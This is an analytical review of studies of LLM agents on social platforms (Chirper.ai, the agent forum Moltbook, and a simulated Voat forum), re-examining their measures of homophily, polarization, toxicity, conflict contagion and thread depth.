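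To test for influence, they checked whether an agent's score moved towards the average of the accounts it followed, comparing each agent with its own usual level and allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given week. They found clear movement only in weeks 33 to 48. When the followed accounts' average was one standard deviation higher, the agent's change in score the next week was 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations higher.

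This estimate could be wrong if agents and the accounts they follow influence each other at the same time. The researchers therefore made another estimate, using only the part of the followed accounts' scores that could be predicted from the accounts one step further away, which those accounts followed. The effects were larger, at 0.07 and 0.25. This method assumes that the more distant accounts affect an agent only through the accounts in between, which is doubtful on a platform that also shows popular and random posts. The result is more convincing than a simple rise in similarity between neighbours, but the effect appears in only 16 of 52 weeks and its size depends on the method.

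### Why the political measures disagree

Hashemi and Macy also looked at politics, using GPT-4o Mini to label posts that contained any of 253 political terms. They scored each agent from −1 (entirely conservative) to 1 (entirely liberal) and kept those with at least five political posts and a score at least 0.25 from zero. This left 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives, together about 6% of all agents.

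The table compares their results with the human figures they cite. The last column shows the value each measure would take if agents followed accounts at random.

| Measure | Human figure | Chirper.ai | Random following on Chirper.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group ratio | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Same-group ratio | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Polarization | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.78 | about 0.69 |
| Assortativity | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0 |

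Agents appear more divided than people by the cross-group ratio and polarization, but less divided by the same-group ratio and assortativity. Hashemi and Macy conclude that agents cluster less by group but are more polarized. The measures conflict mostly because the two sides differ in size.

Liberals are 84% of these agents, so random pairing would put 74% of follows between accounts on the same side. The same-group ratio of 1.23 means that about 91% of follows were on the same side, which is consistent with the cross-group ratio of 0.34, meaning that about 9% crossed sides. With these group sizes, the same-group ratio cannot exceed about 1.36 even if no follow crosses sides, so the agents could not have reached the human figure of 1.40.

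Polarization measures how far the accounts an agent follows lean to one side. A value as high as 0.78 is possible only if the scale runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the accounts are on one side. If an agent followed accounts at random, 84% of them would be liberal, and it would score 2 × (0.84 − 0.50), or about 0.68. Most of the 0.78 therefore reflects the shortage of conservatives.

Assortativity is low because its baseline depends on each group's number of ties rather than its number of accounts. Newman's coefficient equals 1 minus the observed share of mixed ties divided by the expected share. If the expected share were based on the number of accounts, it would be 26% and the coefficient would be 0.66. A coefficient of 0.13 requires an expected share of about 10%, which happens if conservatives hold only about 5% of the tie-ends. Randomly pairing tie-ends would then put 90%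 of follows within one side, close to the 91% observed. The average conservative would have less than a third as many ties as the average liberal, and more than four fifths of conservatives' ties would be with liberals.

Which measure is better depends on why conservative agents have so few ties. If they joined late or posted little, assortativity is right to discount the effect. If liberal agents avoided them because of their politics, their lack of ties is a result of homophily, and assortativity does not show it.

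The 5% may also be wrong. Hashemi and Macy give an assortativity of 0.21 for the synthetic networks of Chang and colleagues, which have the same cross-group ratio of 0.34. Those networks had almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so 0.21 would require one party to account for only about an eighth of the tie-ends. That is hard to believe, so Hashemi and Macy may have calculated the coefficient in some other way for both networks. Publishing the number of follows within and between the two sides would show whether the 5% is right.

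The human figure of 0.58 is not a useful comparison, because it does not seem to describe political ties. Calculated the same way as Chirper.ai's 0.66, the Twitter ratio of 0.53 would become 0.47, which would make the agents more segregated than Twitter users. However, Hashemi and Macy left out agents with mixed views, who might have linked the two sides. They also judged agents' politics from posts across the whole year, so some of the agreement between neighbours could have developed after they connected.

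### Toxic agents and toxic replies

The comparison with people is firmer for toxicity, because Hashemi and Macy used the same coefficient that Saveski and colleagues used for Twitter. When one toxic post was enough to count an agent as toxic, assortativity was 0.064, against 0.125 and 0.150 for the two groups of Twitter users. When they compared accounts with at least four toxic posts and accounts with none, it was 0.100, against 0.200 and 0.228. The agents' figure is about half the human one under both definitions, and the absolute gap is larger under the stricter one, although Hashemi and Macy write that it narrows. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since the Twitter users were discussing news or elections and the agents wrote about everything.

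Under the stricter definition, the cross-group and same-group ratios and the assortativity coefficient imply that toxic agents were about 16% of the accounts compared but held at least 42% of the tie-ends. This is probably because agents that post more gain more ties and have more chances to write four toxic posts. Toxicity itself does not seem to attract attention, since 80% of toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their harmless posts.

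Coppolillo and colleagues examined whether toxicity spreads from posts to comments. They counted a text as toxic if its classifier score was in the top tenth, and counted an agent as exposed to a post if the agent commented on it. The more posts an agent had commented on, the more likely it was to have written a toxic comment, and this probability was higher for toxic posts than for harmless ones.

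A rising probability alone is not evidence of influence. An agent that writes a toxic comment 2% of the time, whatever it reads, has a 64% chance of having written one after 50 comments and a 95% chance after 150. The higher probability for toxic posts is better evidence, but agents chose which posts to comment on, and quarrelsome agents may seek out toxic posts. The researchers could also predict with 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic comment from the number of toxic posts it had commented on. Always answering yes would have been right 61% of the time. Some of that improvement must come from agents that comment more, because they have more chances both to encounter toxic posts and to write toxic replies.

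They also report that agents that often answered toxic posts with toxic comments wrote fewer unprovoked ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation is built into the measure. They counted unprovoked toxicity as a share of all an agent's toxic comments, so each toxic reply to a toxic post automatically lowers that share. A fairer test would compare how often the same agent writes toxic replies to toxic posts and to harmless ones, which would hold the agent's character constant.

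## Conflict and conversation on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook is a forum that copies Reddit's layout and opened in late January 2026. People can read it but are not supposed to post. Agents on Chirper.ai play characters that people invented for them, whereas most Moltbook agents' profiles are about AI or technology, and many describe a helpful assistant. Because nobody asked the Moltbook agents to imitate human users, their posts show how language models quarrel and converse by default, or at least under the forum's instructions.

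### Agents on a timer

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. An agent typically runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an AI assistant working on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent registers, and the owner confirms the account by e-mail and with a post on X. A timer then wakes the agent at regular intervals, which Moltbook cut from a few hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Owners can give an agent a personality in a settings file, but they do not have to approve its posts.

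In a simulation, researchers choose the models, the personas and the feed, but on Moltbook thousands of owners made their own choices, and the public data do not include the model or prompt behind each agent. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, see this variety as an advantage because it allows outcomes that no single researcher designed. It also makes any outcome hard to trace to its cause. The agents are not modelled on particular people, so a difference from Reddit users is not a copying error. A model playing an irritable football fan might behave quite differently from the same model working as an assistant.

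In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the two founders would join its AI laboratory (Sobhan 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (Curry 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the forum would stay open. Agents were still posting on 6 May, the last day in the archive that Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*.

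### Why threads end so early

Feng and colleagues collected about a million posts and 3.2 million comments by 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February. On Moltbook, 65.6% of posts had no comments, compared with about 37% on Reddit. Agents reciprocated only 2.9% of the ties formed by commenting, and replies to replies accounted for 0.5%.

The 65.6% share of posts without comments is misleading, because 57.2% of all posts were entries in a token-trading scheme, each a short string of code. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. If none of these entries received a comment, only about 20% of the remaining posts went unanswered ((65.6 − 57.2) / 42.8), and an ordinary post on Moltbook was more likely to get a comment than a post on Reddit. The true share would be higher if some entries did receive comments, but probably few did.

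Thread depth is more informative because it can be calculated only for posts that received comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and only 0.5% of threads reached depth 3. On Reddit, the median post with comments has a chain three deep, so about half of such threads reach that depth.

Missing data cannot explain a gap of this size. Moltbook's data interface does not give full access to long threads, so Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 of the busiest ones again in full. They may still have missed replies in medium-sized threads, but the median thread had only two commenters, so most threads were too short to be missing many replies.

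The checklist probably explains much of the shallowness. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that it sends an agent to the feed and then on to its next task, not back to its own posts. This fits their finding that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, while they estimate that 30% to 40% of Reddit authors do. Agents also responded strongly to other changes in their instructions. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of actions fell by 88%. The same models might have much longer conversations if the checklist told them to answer their commenters.

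Most agents may also never have commented. Feng and colleagues report an average of 137.8 comments per agent, but dividing the total comments in their data by the total number of agents gives 21. The larger figure makes sense if it covers only agents that commented, which would be about 22,900 agents, or 15%. The archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used has a similar imbalance, with 177,496 agents that posted and 20,309 that commented. An agent that never comments cannot return a comment, so reciprocity would be low even if the commenters were sociable.

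### Comments that do not argue

Zerhoudi and colleagues also asked whether comments engage with the posts they answer. They sorted pairs of messages using a classifier trained on public debates and social media. The classifier found support in 34.2% of pairs, rephrasing in 1.3%, conflict in 0.01%, and no argumentative relation in 64.6%.

The researchers describe the 64.6% as comments with no connection in content to earlier messages, which is too strong. A comment that thanks the author, asks a question or tells a similar story makes no argument, but it can still be about the post. The researchers also report that comments share only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post, though elsewhere they give 0.69%. Many relevant comments would also have low overlap. If a post uses 100 different words and a comment uses 30, five of them from the post, the two use 125 different words in total, so the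 overlap is 5 / 125 = 4%. The researchers did not run the classifier or the vocabulary measure on Reddit comments, so we can't tell how much people's comments would differ.

The figure for conflict seems implausibly low. Feng and colleagues found conflict in at least 3.6% of comments using a much narrower definition, which covers insults and personal attacks but not mere disagreement. Disagreement should be more common than insults, so the classifier probably missed nearly all of it.

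Comparisons between depths are more reliable than the overall shares, as long as the classifier makes the same errors at each depth. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of a post and its first comment with a similar number of pairs of first and second comments. Rephrasing and unrelated replies were both more common between the comments. The rare longer conversations on Moltbook therefore seem to become repetitive rather than argumentative.

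### Contagion without escalation

Feng and colleagues found signs that conflict spreads. The share of hostile comments rose from 3.6% to 13.7% when the post itself was hostile. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% when it was not. Yet most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral. The researchers conclude that agents shun hostile agents.

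These findings are compatible because contagion concerns the tone of any reply that comes, while a quarrel can grow only if replies keep coming. Of the 1.48 million comments in Ben chaabane and colleagues' archive, 189,441 came after the first reply in a chain, or about 128 per 1,000. If hostile comments draw replies at the same rate, 1,000 of them will receive 128 replies, of which 33 (25.9%) will be hostile. Those 33 will receive about four replies, of which one will be hostile. Each hostile comment makes further hostility more likely, but at these rates it leads to far fewer than one new hostile comment on average, so quarrels die out.

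If each reply depended only on the comment before it, hostility would not keep rising in longer threads either. As in the earlier invented example, the share of hostile comments would level off, here at about 13%.

The claim that agents deliberately disengage is weaker. Most comments on Moltbook get no reply, whether hostile or friendly, so silence after an insult is evidence of restraint only if insults get fewer replies than other comments. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Much of that difference may come from the token entries, which a classifier would presumably label neutral and few agents would answer, but the result still doesn't suggest that agents avoid negativity.

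Feng and colleagues labelled messages with a single LLM judge, which they prompted with one message at a time. To recognise conflict, the judge had to decide whether insulting language was directed at someone else, but it could not see the message that the writer was answering. A sarcastic "brilliant work, as always" could pass as praise, and a quoted insult as an attack.

The 11.1% is also puzzling because it is three times the rate of hostile comments under calm posts. Hostility may rise with thread depth, or contentious threads may attract more comments and so supply more of the later ones. The second explanation seems more likely, since long threads on human platforms also tend to be more toxic.

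### Could the subject alone explain it?

A hostile post and a hostile comment may have a common cause in the subject under discussion. In the following invented forum, each post gets one comment, and the comment's tone depends only on the subject:

| Subject | Posts | Hostile posts | Chance that a comment is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1,000 | 130 | 20% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 70 | 2% |

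The 200 hostile posts will receive 130 × 0.20 + 70 × 0.02 = 27.4 hostile comments on average, or 13.7%. The 9,800 calm posts will receive 870 × 0.20 + 8,930 × 0.02 = 352.6, or 3.6%. These match the percentages Feng and colleagues found, even though no agent in this forum reacts to hostility.

The example works only if comments on politics are ten times as hostile as other comments, a large but not absurd difference. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work that found toxicity on the platform concentrated in political and economic discussions. The comparison between early and later comments has the same weakness, because hostile early comments are also more likely on contentious subjects.

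The evidence on Moltbook fits emotional contagion but does not establish it. That would require comparing replies under the same post, or shuffling comments among posts on the same subject to see how much of the association remains.

### What follows a negative message

Ben chaabane and colleagues studied sentiment, a broader measure than conflict, since a complaint about a software bug is negative without being hostile. They labelled 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments with a classifier that agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 test messages. The alternatives they tried scored between 39% and 62%. The table shows how often each kind of message led to each kind of reply:

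| Message answered | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Most replies to negative messages were neutral, but the last row shows that neutral replies would be just as common if agents ignored what they were answering, so this does not support the researchers' conclusion that agents neutralise negativity. After a negative message, negative replies are about ten percentage points more common than in the shuffled data, and positive replies are about ten points less common. Emotional contagion would produce this pattern, although a shared subject could produce it too.

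The paper's title refers to a comparison with human networks, but the paper takes its human figures from published studies and does not run its classifier on human data. The rates of negative replies on Moltbook, 29.7% to negative messages and 17.4% to neutral ones, are almost the same as the rates of toxic replies that Saveski and colleagues found on Twitter, 30% to toxic tweets and 18% to others. Toxicity and negative sentiment differ, so this does not prove that agents match people, but it gives no reason to think that agents are less susceptible to negativity.

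The archive provides better evidence on escalation. Negativity hardly changed with depth, making up 19.6% of first replies and 19.9% of later ones. Positive replies fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, replaced by neutral ones. Only 8% of posts were negative, far less than for comments, but most of that gap probably reflects the token entries and the usual difference between starting a topic and responding to one.

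Ben Chaabane and colleagues found little sign that negativity carries over from one day to the next. The average sentiment of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with that of comments on the same day and 0.54 with that of comments on the next day. They had expected the next-day correlation to be higher if moods spread. But half of the first comments on Moltbook arrive within a minute, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so any contagion would show up mainly on the same day, where this test would miss it.

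The busiest agents also contributed to the pattern. When the researchers removed the most active tenth, the share of negative replies to negative messages fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. A few agents trading complaints could therefore explain much of the apparent contagion, although removing the busiest agents may also have changed the baseline.

### A model of persona, stimulus and reaction

Hasan and Shahid (2026), in *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, tried to separate an agent's temperament from its responses to others. They labelled profiles, posts and comments with 28 emotions and gave each emotion three coordinates between 0 and 1 for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Neutral is at (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) and joy at (0.92, 0.72, 0.70). They compared each agent's profile (its persona), posts (the stimulus) and comments (the reaction). If an agent's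 comments were close to the posts but far from its profile, they called the agent stimulus-driven.

Neutral messages dominated, and anger, fear and disgust were rare, as in the other studies. Stimulus-driven agents were the largest group among those the researchers could classify. This is not clear evidence of contagion, because an agent with a joyful profile whose posts and comments are all neutral would also count as stimulus-driven. Its comments would be at distance 0 from the posts and 0.51 from its profile. The researchers also describe the stimulus inconsistently, sometimes as another agent's post and sometimes as the agent's own. If it is the agent's own, the result means only that agents write comments in much the same tone as their posts.

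Many agents also could not be classified because they lacked a profile, a post or a comment. Because of limits on the translation service, only about a third of the dataset's 3.1 million comments were analysed.

### Matched communities on Reddit

Feng and colleagues also compared Moltbook with Reddit. Conflict was about equally common in agents' and people's posts, but much more common in people's comments than in agents'. The study took its human messages from a general Reddit dataset without matching the communities, so some of the difference could come from the subjects discussed. If the judge also labelled the token entries, conflict was about 2.3 times as common in agents' ordinary posts as in all their posts (1 / 0.428), and therefore more common than in people's posts.

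Goyal and colleagues removed much of the effect of topic by choosing five communities that exist on both platforms under similar names: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and *offmychest*, where people confide personal troubles. They compared 73,899 agent messages with 189,838 human ones from the same two weeks, using a list of words for each emotion. Words expressing anger made up 0.2% of agents' comments and 1.0% of people's. Swearing was 92% rarer in agents' comments. The differences remained when the researchers capped the number of messages per author, so a few prolific agents do not explain them.

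This is the strongest evidence that Moltbook's agents are calmer than people. Word lists miss sarcasm and polite contempt, which formal writers may use instead of swearing, but they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of five. Agents differed most from people in *offmychest* and technology. In *offmychest* the difference was mainly in emotional and personal language, so agents differ most where people reveal the most about themselves.

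The same word counts give little support to the idea that people escalate where agents do not. People used anger words more often than agents did, but barely more in comments (1.0% of words) than in posts (0.9%). Agents' share was 0.2% in both. Feng and colleagues saw a sharp increase among people, and the disagreement may reflect their choice of Reddit data or the difference between angry words and personal attacks.

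Moltbook resembles human platforms more closely in its overall statistics than in its threads. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human platforms, a few agents were extremely active, popularity was very uneven, and attention to posts faded with time. But Moltbook's threads hardly ever develop into conversations, so a simulation that matches only these general patterns could still produce unrealistic arguments.

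### Little sorting by interest

Agents on Moltbook show little sign of seeking out others with similar interests. They seldom act on the interests they declare. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5% of shuffled pairs exceeded, and only 5.8% of agents' posts and 11% of their comments exceeded it when compared with their own profiles. Posts therefore match profiles at almost the chance rate, and would give little help to an agent looking for others with the same interests.

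Goyal and colleagues found that 33.8% of Moltbook agents were active in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. Part of this difference arises because Moltbook is smaller, so five communities make up a larger share of it.

The feed seems to determine which agents meet. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened when one commented on a new post that had few upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that direct interaction did not make agents' writing more similar, whereas Hashemi and Macy reported growing similarity on Chirper.ai. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents keep no lasting memory between sessions, which is one likely reason their writing did not converge.

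### Human hands and scripts

Some of the hostility and conversation on Moltbook may not come from agents acting on their own. According to Li, security researchers found the platform's database open to anyone, which let people post directly as any agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled just one agent. But 71% of these accounts had neither a picture nor a biography, so one person could easily have opened many of them.

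Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while an agent prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. Intervals of 4, 5 and 3 hours score 0.20, while intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours score 1.06. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

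The method probably overstates human influence. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only with probability p each time will score about √(1 − p). If it posts half the time, it scores 0.71, which is in the ambiguous range, without any human involvement. Interruptions can raise the score further. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours at the start of February. Unless the calculation leaves out that gap, an agent that made 20 posts at exact four-hour intervals and one after the shutdown would score above 1.4 and count as human-influenced.

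Li's main check was the restart, when owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and Li infers that agents run by people came back first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of agents with regular timing, 47.9%, for 3 to 6 February as a whole, and attributes this to automated agents resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, so the restart does not show which agents people were steering.

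Scripts are easier to identify. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, and when several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. They produced 32% of the comments in Li's early data, which could badly distort any study of that week. In the larger collection that Feng and colleagues used, the same comments would make up about 4%.

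Human steering could affect the measured hostility more than the measured contagion. Posts attacking humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. Li attributes the drop to people who had prompted such posts and did not return, though a passing fad would look the same. If a person wrote a hostile post and autonomous agents answered it, the replies would still show how agents respond to hostility. That does not hold if one person directed both sides of a quarrel, because the replies would then show how that person writes. Regular posting times cannot rule this out, since a person can prompt an agent to pick fights and still run it on a regular schedule.

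## A simulated Voat forum run thirty times and compared with the original

Neither Chirper.ai nor Moltbook copies a particular human community, so researchers can compare their agents with people only in general terms. Tomašević and colleagues instead simulated a real forum, v/technology on the defunct site Voat. They ran the simulation 30 times for 30 days each and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day windows from the original forum.

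*I Can't Keep It Up* (Mekacher and Papasavva, 2022), published with an archive of Voat, reports that the site opened in April 2014, promoted itself as a home for free speech and took in users whose communities Reddit had banned. It closed on 25 December 2020 when its money ran out. Among the 25 collections of comments that Avalle and colleagues analysed, Voat's news and politics forums had the highest share of toxic comments, at 19%, about twice the share in Reddit's news forum. Most developers train their models not to write toxic comments, so Tomašević and colleagues used an open 24-billion-parameter model without the usual restrictions on abusive language.

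### The simulator and its agents

The agents ran on Y Social, a simulator that Rossetti, Stella and colleagues describe in *Y Social* (2024) as a digital twin, a virtual replica that researchers can experiment on instead of the original. They built it partly because platforms share less and less data with researchers, and partly because outsiders cannot observe how ranking algorithms affect behaviour. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram, notes that the original demonstration of Y Social produced plausible threads but did not compare them with real data. The Voat study makes that comparison. Others have since extended the simulator. For example, *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) simulated arguments about an Italian election.

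Each agent's persona includes an age, an education, a few interests, one of four right-wing political leanings and one of four levels of toxicity, from "Absolutely No" to "Extremely". An agent's toxicity level applies to everything it writes. The researchers weighted the personas towards the populist and religious right but did not otherwise try to match them to Voat's users.

When the simulator activates an agent, the agent first answers anyone who has mentioned it. It then gets one to ten actions. For each, the model chooses between doing nothing and two options that the simulator draws from posting, sharing a link, commenting, reading and searching. If the model picks commenting, the simulator chooses a random post from a feed of recent ones and shows the model the last three items in the thread. The links come from a fixed list of 1,000 that Voat users had shared.

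The agents have no memory of earlier conversations. If two agents trade insults on Monday and meet in a new thread on Thursday, neither agent's prompt includes the quarrel. Only an agent's list of interests carries over, and it shifts towards the subjects the agent has engaged with.

The researchers used 10 windows from 2017 to set the size of the forum, its turnover and how often agents acted. The 30 runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

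### What matched and what did not

The last column of the table divides the gap between the two averages by their typical standard deviation:

| Measure, per 30 days | Simulation | Voat | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | 0.2 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | 0.2 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | 0.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | 0.9 |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
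| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Core as a share of the largest component | 19.6% | 5.1% | 7.3 |

The simulation matches Voat best on users, opening posts and daily activity, but these depend heavily on the settings. The test was also lenient for these measures because the real windows varied so much. The 99% confidence interval for their average number of opening posts runs from 495 to 642, so any simulated average between about 480 and 660 would have produced overlapping intervals.

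The number of opening posts had a standard deviation of 146 across the real windows but only 32 across the runs. Voat had breaking news and waves of users arriving after Reddit's bans, whereas the runs differed only in their random choices. The simulation therefore reproduces an average month but not the variation between quiet and busy months.

Repeating the simulation changed the conclusion about conversation. The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a single run with a smaller model. Its threads averaged 2.06 messages against 2.09 on Voat, which looked like a close match. Across 30 runs with the larger model, simulated threads averaged 2.53 messages against 2.25 on Voat, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The new model may explain part of the change, but comparing one run with one window of Voat data is unreliable with any model. If average thread length follows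 a bell curve across the Voat windows, about one window in ten had threads at least as long as those in the average run. A researcher who used only one of those windows would not have noticed that the simulated threads were longer than usual.

On average, 90% of the topics in a run had a counterpart on Voat. High overlap was likely, since the links came from Voat and the standard for a match was loose. In one run, the closest match for both a topic about medicine and genetics and a topic about voting was a Voat topic about layoffs in Silicon Valley.

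### Replies missing from the real data

The average simulated thread had an opening post and 1.53 comments, or 2.53 messages in all. The average real thread had 1.25 comments, so the agents seem to comment slightly more than people did. But the real data probably leave out much of the conversation.

The Voat data come from the collection described in *Multi-Platform Aggregated Dataset of Online Communities (MADOC)* (Mitrović Dankulov, Tomašević and colleagues, 2025). The collection includes only direct comments on Voat posts, because its source does not fully record which comment answered which. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, also reports having no second-level comments. The simulated threads, however, include replies at every depth.

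Unless the study had fuller data, its comparison may wrongly show the simulated threads as longer than the real ones. If more than 18% of the comments on the real forum were replies to other comments, its complete threads were longer than the simulated ones (1.25 / 0.82 = 1.52). If at least half were replies, as in r/news and r/science on Reddit, an average thread on v/technology would have had at least 3.5 messages. The agents probably commented less than people did.

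Because of the missing replies, Voat's true share of pairs who interacted again was probably also above the measured 8.7%, and so further from the simulation's 5.9%. If two users argued for ten comments under somebody else's post, none of their replies to each other would appear in the data.

### A forum without regulars

The researchers took each forum's largest connected component, the biggest group of users linked directly or through others, and used a statistical model to divide it into a densely connected core and a sparsely connected periphery. The simulated core had about 80 of 406 agents, compared with about 22 of 435 users in the window of real Voat data that the first version of the study examined.

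A few users wrote a larger share of the opening posts on Voat than in the simulation. In a typical window of Voat data, the busiest 1% of users, about six people, wrote 30% of the opening posts, or roughly 170. In a typical simulation run, the busiest six agents wrote 5%, or about 30.

Tomašević and colleagues attribute the simulation's diffuse core to the narrow range of action budgets, the simple feed and the agents' lack of memory. Their formula for the budgets gives about three quarters of agents one action each time they are active, and about one in 400 the maximum of ten. Without memory, an agent has no reason to return to someone it has argued with before, and a feed that ignores popularity does not help any agent become well known.

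One of Voat's rules may also have mattered. Mekacher and Papasavva report that new users could only comment until their comments had earned ten more upvotes than downvotes, and that users lost the right to post if their score fell below ten. The descriptions of the simulation don't include this rule, so new agents could presumably start threads on their first day.

### Hostile posts and milder comments

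The median simulated message had a toxicity score of 0.009, but 12.6% of messages scored above 0.5, so the averages mainly reflect the share of messages that are clearly hostile.

| Average toxicity | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| All messages | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The simulation's opening posts are almost four times as toxic as Voat's, while its comments are 15% less toxic. These errors partly cancel out in the overall average, which is about 20% higher than Voat's. Comments scored six times as high as opening posts on Voat, but only 1.4 times as high in the simulation.

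Voat users often opened a thread with a news link and a fairly neutral remark, and the hostility came in the comments. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that their prompts encouraged agents to criticise the articles they shared. The personas probably contributed too, because an agent with an "Extremely" toxic persona is as hostile when sharing a link as when answering an opponent, whereas a person who is abusive in an argument can still post an ordinary headline.

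This error matters because the study's stated aims include testing moderation. Multiplying the averages by the numbers of messages shows that opening posts account for about a third of all toxicity in the simulation but only a ninth on Voat. A rule that removed hostile opening posts would therefore look far more effective in the simulation than it would have been on Voat.

The classifier may also score agents' and people's writing differently. Its developers trained it on a large set of machine-generated statements to detect implicit hate speech against minority groups. It may therefore recognise hostility more easily in the agents' writing than in the slang of Voat users, or miss insults that don't target a group. If it missed more of the human hostility, Voat's comments would be even more toxic relative to the agents' than the table suggests.

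### No escalation within threads

Toxicity in the simulation rises with depth, but the depth-shuffle test showed that the whole rise comes from the difference between posts and comments. The correlation between depth and toxicity was 0.122, within the range of 0.121 to 0.127 that shuffling produced.

The p-value was 0.896, which is consistent with a one-sided test in which about 90% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as high as the unshuffled data. If toxicity changed at all below the first comment, it fell slightly.

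The test was probably sensitive enough to detect even a slight escalation, although shallow threads can make it too weak. Shuffling the roughly 900 comments in an average run would normally give a much wider range of correlations than the one reported, so the researchers probably pooled all 30 runs, about 27,000 comments.

The design makes escalation unlikely, however. An agent's toxicity level is fixed, and it cannot carry hostility toward another agent from one thread to the next. It sees only the last three items in a thread, so an earlier insult can affect its reply only through the messages in between. Agents, calm or hostile, also answer their mentions whenever they become active, so calm agents have little opportunity to leave a thread as calm people do.

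Tomašević and colleagues also attribute the result to the agents' lack of memory and do not present it as a general fact about LLM agents. The result agrees with what Avalle and colleagues found in long human conversations, including Voat's, but a simulation in which conversations cannot easily escalate would produce the same agreement whether or not its agents argued like people.

The researchers report no depth-shuffle test on real Voat comments, and data limited to direct comments would not allow one. Mekacher and Papasavva's archive records the depth of each comment, though not which comment it answered. This is enough for the test, which needs only depth and toxicity.

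### Memory, personas and activity settings

To find out which settings caused these results, the researchers changed one at a time in separate 10-day runs. These runs had fewer than five active agents per day, compared with 37 in the main simulation, and an average toxicity of 0.459, compared with 0.143. Effect sizes from these runs may therefore not carry over to the main simulation.

Neutral personas cut toxicity by 47% but still left it at about 0.245, above the average in the main simulation. Comments became only 26% less toxic, so toxicity in opening posts must have fallen much more, by well over half on a rough calculation. This is the best evidence that the personas cause the excess hostility in opening posts.

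The activity settings had large effects on conversation. Threads became 65% longer with a comment-to-post ratio of 50 to 1 and 22% shorter with a ratio of 2 to 1. Flattening the distribution of action budgets, so that more agents could do several things at a time, roughly halved the core's share of the network. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made little difference.

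None of these variants gave the agents a memory, so the researchers' explanation for the diffuse core remains untested. Memory might help create regulars, but the activity settings alone can greatly change the size of the core.

The first version of the study has more direct evidence about memory, from 158 exchanges in which two agents took turns for at least three messages. It measured how closely the wording of each message resembled that of earlier ones. An agent's messages were no more like its own earlier messages than like its opponent's, so the personas did not give agents recognisable voices. Messages further apart were also less alike, which the researchers link to the three-item limit on what agents can see. However, only 17 pairs of messages were more than three turns apart, because the exchanges averaged 3.4 messages.

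### Who answered whom

The study does not test for homophily, and its design leaves little room for it. An agent decides to comment before it sees a post, and the simulator then picks the post at random from the feed, so agents cannot seek out others like themselves. The first version of the study weighted the four political leanings at 43%, 37%, 11% and 9%. With those weights, random pairing would match two agents of the same leaning 34% of the time (0.43² + 0.37² + 0.11² + 0.09²). Simulated replies should join agents of the same leaning at about that rate, and if they did, the result would reflect random pairing, not the agents' preferences.

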